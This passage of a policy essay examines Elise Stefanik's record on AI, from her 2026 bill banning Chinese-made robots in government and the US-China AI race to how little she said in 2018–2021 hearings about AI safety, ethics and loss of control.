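Stefanik's remarks on AI between March 2021 and 2026 are harder to trace, but this gap in the record doesn't show that she had lost interest. Her statements from 2026 are mostly about keeping Chinese products, companies and spies out of the United States.

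The American Security Robotics Act comes closest to AI. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, introduced it on 26 March 2026. Votewiser's *Elise M. Stefanik NY Republican Representative* lists Stefanik's House version as H.R. 8189, dated 2 April. The bill would stop the federal government from buying or operating ground robots made by "foreign entities of concern", including humanoid robots and autonomous patrol machines. It would also bar the use of federal funds in connection with them, according to KSL's *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots*.

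The senators' joint announcement, Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries* (2026), justifies the bill by asserting, without citing evidence, that advanced Chinese robots contain backdoors through which someone could extract data or take control. It mentions AI once, as the rapidly advancing software that runs the robots. Stefanik's statement was more upbeat than the senators'. She wanted to "promote and propel America's robotics superiority" while protecting privacy and national security, and she referred to "adversaries" without naming China.

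The security case for the ban is reasonable, since a government has good cause to be careful about foreign machines with cameras and network connections inside its buildings. The ban would do less for American superiority. Federal agencies might buy more American robots, but a purchasing ban doesn't make those robots any better. The announcement also raises concerns about consumers, who could still buy Chinese robots.

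In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the next defense authorization act. *Stefanik Advances Historic Wins for Fort Drum, Rome Labs, Upstate New York*, from Elise Stefanik's office, lists what she secured in it. AI appears several times, mostly in general phrases such as support for its "accelerated modernization". Of the $38 million she itemized for defense technology, $30 million was for quantum projects, many of them connected with the Air Force laboratory at Rome, New York. The item closest to AI was $2.5 million for autonomous battle management. The measures she listed for confronting China include limits on defense contractors that work with Chinese military companies, checks on trucking firms, and the removal of Chinese equipment from port cranes.

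Her press releases give the same impression. Capitol Releases' *Elise M. Stefanik*, an outside archive, lists 25 between December 2025 and early June 2026, and none has AI in its title. Titles are only a rough guide, since the June release does discuss AI.

Her emphasis on talent had shifted too. In 2021 she wanted to keep foreign experts in the country. In March 2026, in one of the posts that Votewiser reproduces, she wrote that American universities had "become soft targets for foreign espionage". The next month she introduced two bills to restrict which universities can receive federal research money. She could consistently want to welcome most foreign researchers and keep out spies. But Langevin had warned in 2018 about a strategy that simply counters one country, and most of what she proposed on China in 2026 fits that description.

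### Chip exports, Chinese models and regulation

Stefanik's position is unclear on two of the main disputes over AI and China in 2026, which concerned chips and Chinese models. President Trump had allowed the American company Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China, and in January Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported on other Republicans who were trying to limit such sales. Stefanik described her work on the June defense bill as supporting Trump's national security agenda, but her warnings since 2018 suggest she would favor keeping such chips out of China.

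Other House Republicans took the lead on Chinese models. In April 2026 the chairmen of two committees opened an investigation into the growing American use of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Many of these models are cheap and open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The chairmen were also concerned about distillation, in which a company trains a model on a rival model's answers.

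Stefanik did not mention chip exports, Chinese models or AI regulation in her June release, which lists dozens of provisions. This is weak evidence of her views, since members of Congress don't normally set out their views in a list of wins in a defense bill.

### Has the United States fallen behind?

For the most capable models, the answer to Stefanik's December 2018 question is still no. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the best independent count available, counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). It also found that Chinese models had "rapidly closed the quality gap" and that China led in publications and patents. Stefanik had cited patents in 2018 as a sign of American decline. Which country leads therefore depends on the measure, as her follow-up to Porter implied.

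Those figures are for 2024, which is a long time ago in AI. The evidence for 2026 is more recent but softer, because it consists of judgments by American politicians, journalists and think tanks rather than tests of the models. They mostly agree with one another:

- In April, the Associated Press described China as "narrowing the gap", in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026).
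- The same month, Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee that China was a "fast-following adversary" that hoped to overtake the United States by 2030.
- In July, Cotton wrote that the United States led in the most advanced closed models (those that companies keep to themselves) but that Chinese progress "highlights alarming gaps". His letter is in Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026).
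- In late 2026, CNAS gave the general view as being that the United States was still ahead at the frontiers of AI.

Porter's answer has therefore held up well. The United States was ahead in 2018 and still is, and the threat to its lead was real. The forecast that Stefanik repeated in 2021 is harder to judge, because it covers the ten years to 2031 and depended on what Washington did by 2025. If the American lead survives, the commission's supporters and critics could still disagree about whether the country heeded the warning or never needed it.

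China has gained the most ground in using AI, rather than inventing it, and this is the part of the competition that Schmidt worried about in 2020. CNAS made its remark about the frontier under the title "Is China Winning the AI Race That Matters?" In July, Cotton complained that American companies were relying more and more on Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans wanted the president to back low-cost American alternatives. Stefanik had feared in 2018 that China would corner the market in technology the United States needed, but in 2026 China was giving much of its AI away and Americans were choosing to use it.

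## What she said and left out about safety, ethics and risk

When Stefanik warned about AI, she usually meant that China might get ahead. People also worry about AI for other reasons. A government can do harm with AI that works as intended, and a crisis between two countries with automated weapons could escalate into war. An AI system can also fail, or stop responding to the people in charge of it, with no enemy involved. AI safety is mostly about failure and loss of control, though it overlaps with security because an enemy can try to make a system fail.

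Reducing one of these risks can increase another. For example, a country that fields AI quickly to avoid losing to a rival has less time for the testing that could prevent accidents. The table sorts Stefanik's main remarks and her bill under the three risks.

| Risk | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Losing to a rival | Her warnings in January 2018, December 2018 and March 2021 |
| Misuse, or escalation in war | The 2018 bill's clause on military risk; her March 2021 warning about adversaries' use of AI |
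| AI that fails or escapes control | No direct remark in the hearings of 2018 and 2020 or her March 2021 opening statement; the nearest is a sentence on human oversight in September 2020 |

### The bill's clauses on risk, ethics and privacy

Three of the ten topics in the 2018 bill, which Bill Sponsor reproduces, cover possible harms from AI.

The clause on military risk covers "risks associated with United States and foreign country advances" in the military use of AI, and names the law of armed conflict, international humanitarian law and "escalation dynamics". The two bodies of law are largely the same and require an attacker to tell fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The commission would therefore have to ask whether a machine can make such judgments. Escalation dynamics are the ways a conflict grows. For example, if each side's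 automated defenses react to the other's within seconds, a false alarm could lead to an exchange of fire before any officer understands what is happening.

This clause treats American weapons, as well as foreign ones, as a possible source of danger. Stefanik didn't describe American weapons that way at the hearings, so the clause is the best evidence that she saw risks beyond the United States falling behind.

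The ethics clause is much vaguer. It covers "associated ethical considerations" of AI "as it will be used for future applications", but gives no examples and doesn't mention bias, accountability or human control. Read literally, it also excludes AI already in use, such as the military's Project Maven algorithms, which the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) describes as identifying insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria. The commission was unlikely to read the clause that strictly.

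The privacy clause calls for measures to protect the privacy and security of data. They would help keep personal records away from hackers, but they have little to do with whether an AI system behaves reliably, except that they could prevent tampering with the data it learns from. Lisa Porter, the Pentagon research official, told the subcommittee in December 2018 that adversaries would try to "mess with your data" so that a system learned the wrong thing.

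The bill doesn't explicitly mention accidents, testing, reliability or loss of control. It mentions human oversight only in its definition of AI, which includes systems that work in unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", and it doesn't require the commission to study the dangers of that lack of oversight. The commission was allowed, but not required, to study accidents as a military risk or under the clause that let it add anything relevant to the common defense.

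Congress kept the clause on military risk almost unchanged in section 1051. It limited the ethics clause to uses related to national security and defense, and dropped the clause on privacy. It also added a topic, the evolution of AI and how to manage the technology for national security and defense. "Managing" could include keeping AI systems under control, but it could equally mean running government programs. The general charge was still aimed at faster progress, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) quoted it when asking the public for comments.

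In December 2018 Stefanik told the subcommittee that the new commission would take "a holistic view of the competitiveness of U.S. efforts" and raise the national conversation about AI and security. Langevin's list of the commission's tasks included "ethical and safety considerations for military applications", according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript. Neither her bill nor section 1051 lists safety by name, so Langevin was interpreting the law broadly. The two continued to differ in emphasis for the next two years.

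### What witnesses told her about AI that fails

At the January 2018 hearing, Khanna asked how the United States could stay competitive in AI over the next ten years. At the end of his answer, Scharre warned of "a lot of safety and control and vulnerability problems" in the most advanced systems. He said it was useful to compare these weaknesses to ordinary cybersecurity flaws, though they were not the same. As an example, he said that if airports used AI to scan luggage, someone might trick it and get a bomb through. This illustrated the vulnerability problems, but he didn't explain the control problems. Khanna then moved on to his idea for an AI center.

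Stefanik opened the second round. After her question about data, she turned to genetics and asked the witnesses what concerned them. Scharre said that companies and agencies could not even protect credit card numbers, so he found giant databases of human genomes "a little bit actually scary". He also asked who owns a person's genetic data. Stefanik did not ask a similar question about the dangers of AI in either round.

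Langevin came closest to raising loss of control. He said it had been "a real wakeup call" to hear the businessman Elon Musk describe AI as the biggest existential threat humanity faces. He asked how the United States could make sure that other countries developed such technologies responsibly. But he had packed this into a long series of questions, and none of the witnesses took up Musk's warning:

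- Cheng wanted companies as well as governments to have a say in international rules for AI.
- Scharre returned to education and immigration.
- Carter talked about the global reach of American companies and the need to work with like-minded countries.

When Langevin's time ran out, Stefanik called on Ralph Abraham, a Louisiana Republican. Abraham had earlier described AI as a computer that "actually thinks for itself" and then acts on its thoughts. Now he said that AI gave him pause, but he asked about synthetic biology instead, which he said worried him more. The House Armed Services Committee's transcript shows that members of both parties were uneasy about AI, but nobody asked how a system might escape human control or how to prevent it.

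Porter was more specific in December. In her opening statement she told the subcommittee that current AI systems "cannot explain what they do", which makes them hard to trust. A system trained on millions of examples may give the right answer for a bad reason, and its users can't easily check. She said DARPA was working on models whose decisions would be easier to explain, without losing much performance.

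She also warned about spoofing, in which someone alters what a system sees to fool it. When Veasey asked what DARPA's $2 billion would pay for, she described researchers at Berkeley who had put tape on stop signs, which led an AI system to misread them as 45-mile-an-hour speed limit signs. A human driver would probably have ignored the tape, but a vision system picks up on patterns that people may not notice, and a small change to those patterns can mislead it. Porter said the Pentagon had to do "much better" at preventing this before it trusted AI where the stakes were high.

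Stefanik asked her questions after hearing Porter's opening list of weaknesses, but she raised only one of them, the need for training data. Porter returned to trust in her reply, saying researchers also needed "algorithms that we trust". Stefanik asked about the Pentagon's many AI projects in her second round, and House votes then cut the hearing short.

Members can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing. Nobody did so for the January hearing, and the December transcript includes only Larsen's. The contents pages for the September 2020 and March 2021 hearings list written questions from other members but none from Stefanik.

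### September 2020: oversight for the sake of trust

Stefanik made her fullest known remark on the subject at the September 2020 hearing. After praising the simulated dogfight and the missile test, she said that policy on how to use such capabilities was "equally important". She said standards, ethical principles, accountability and an "appropriate level of human oversight" would be "critical to ensuring the American people trust its use".

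This was a real and broad commitment for a single sentence, but she justified it by public trust, and people may trust a dangerous system or distrust a sound one. Much military AI is also secret, so the public has little chance to judge it. Two years earlier, Porter had argued that nobody should rely on a system in combat if an enemy can easily fool it, which is a better reason because it holds even if the public never learns of the weakness.

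In Stefanik's defense, lasting trust usually has to be earned, and one bad accident could destroy it. Schmidt put this more carefully in March 2021, when he said citizens' trust would depend on "justified assurance" that the government's use of AI respected their rights. The word "justified" makes trust depend on how the systems actually behave.

Her next sentence suggests another motive. She told the commissioners that their work was key to a partnership between the military, universities and companies, "built on trust, democratic ideals, and mutual value". The military needs that partnership to get AI, so ethical rules would help speed up its adoption, which was her larger aim. Schmidt made a similar argument that day, saying the commission had discussed ethics partly because "we want to win in a way that is compatible with American values".

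The word "appropriate" leaves open how much human oversight she wanted. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons uses the same word. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not require a person to approve every shot. Schmidt said at the hearing that weapons should not fire without human intervention, which is a stricter standard. He also said the military already had such a rule, but that overstates the directive. Stefanik didn't say which standard she preferred.

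Other members went into more detail. Anthony Brown, a Maryland Democrat, was worried about AI that chooses targets. He cited a federal study of facial recognition in which the software was 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify African American and Asian faces than white ones. In a weapon, that error could kill the wrong person. Griffiths told him that developers had to test algorithms against many different scenarios, and that the people building them should be more diverse. Clyburn recalled trying an AI product that "didn't see my face at all".

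Stefanik's one question was about access to data. She had not returned when Langevin started a second round and asked how to press other countries to use AI ethically. Her absence isn't evidence of indifference, since Langevin had warned that members would probably have to leave to vote, and at one point no Republicans were in the room. According to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, Work told Langevin that 100 officials from 13 democracies had met online that week to discuss how their armed forces could use AI ethically, the first summit of its kind.

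### "Willing to take on risk"

Stefanik used the word "risk" in two ways in her March 2021 opening statement. She warned that AI would bring "significant risks" because adversaries would use it against American interests. A few sentences later she said that the Defense Department "must be willing to take on risk" and that Congress should support it.

She probably meant the second kind to cover spending on unproven technology, because she had just questioned the future of weapons without AI. Asking this of a slow bureaucracy is sensible, since it may otherwise keep buying familiar technology. But the phrase could also cover deploying AI before anyone knows how it will fail, and she set no limit. The statement does not repeat her September remark about ethical principles and human oversight.

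The other three members who gave opening statements that day brought up ethics or civil liberties, according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript. Langevin said that "above all" the commission had made crucial recommendations on building AI ethically and with respect for human rights. Lynch wanted oversight and transparency to protect Americans' civil liberties. Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican who supported the commission's report, argued that Congress had a duty to look at AI's drawbacks as well as its benefits before spending billions on it. He mentioned false positives and too much reliance on "suspected patterns".

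Stefanik's 2026 bill on Chinese robots reflects a worry that backdoors could let a foreign government take control of them. A ban on Chinese products would do nothing to prevent American robots from malfunctioning.

### Two other documents from the period

Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, led the House oversight subcommittee on information technology. In September 2018, a month after section 1051 became law, they published *Rise of the Machines*, a report based on hearings they held that year. They shared Stefanik's wish for American leadership in AI, but organized much of the report around four possible harms: lost jobs, invasions of privacy, biased decisions and malicious use. They also wanted agencies that use AI for important decisions about people to let others inspect the algorithms. Loss of control is not among the four harms, so Stefanik was not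 alone in Congress in paying it little attention. Hurd and Kelly were more direct than she was about misuse and about systems that treat people unfairly.

The second document comes from researchers who work on loss of control. *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) is a joint response by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence to the commission's May 2020 call for comments. The first two are nonprofits concerned with threats to humanity as a whole, and the third is a research center at Berkeley that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. They dated their response 30 September 2020, thirteen days after Stefanik's remark about oversight, and said they hoped to inform the final report. Her commission had given safety specialists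 a formal way to reach Congress and the president, even though her bill had not asked the commission to study their subject.

### Was safety secondary for her, or did she delegate it?

Stefanik arguably delegated safety questions to the commission. Her bill assigned it to study military risk and ethics, and by 2020 it had made ethics one of its main lines of work. A member of Congress who isn't an engineer can reasonably leave such questions to experts. And because her subcommittee dealt with defense, she had less reason than Hurd and Kelly to discuss biased hiring software or lost jobs.

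The remit explains only part of her record, because the failures of military AI are a defense issue. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional hearings in 2017 and 2018 considered what limits to put on military AI and what vulnerabilities it brings. Langevin and Brown, who sat on the same subcommittee, asked about ethics and bias.

Her public case for the commission also suggests that safety came second. None of the four sentences the press quoted from her March 2018 statement mentions safety or ethics. FedScoop's headline, *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI's national security benefits*, omits the risks, although the bill covers them.

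These sources leave out a good deal, including private briefings, her staff's work with the commission and most of her speech to its first meeting. She may have pressed the commissioners on safety there. On the public evidence, safety was a secondary concern that she left to the commission. Her questions to the commissioners in 2020 and 2021 were mostly about data and talent.
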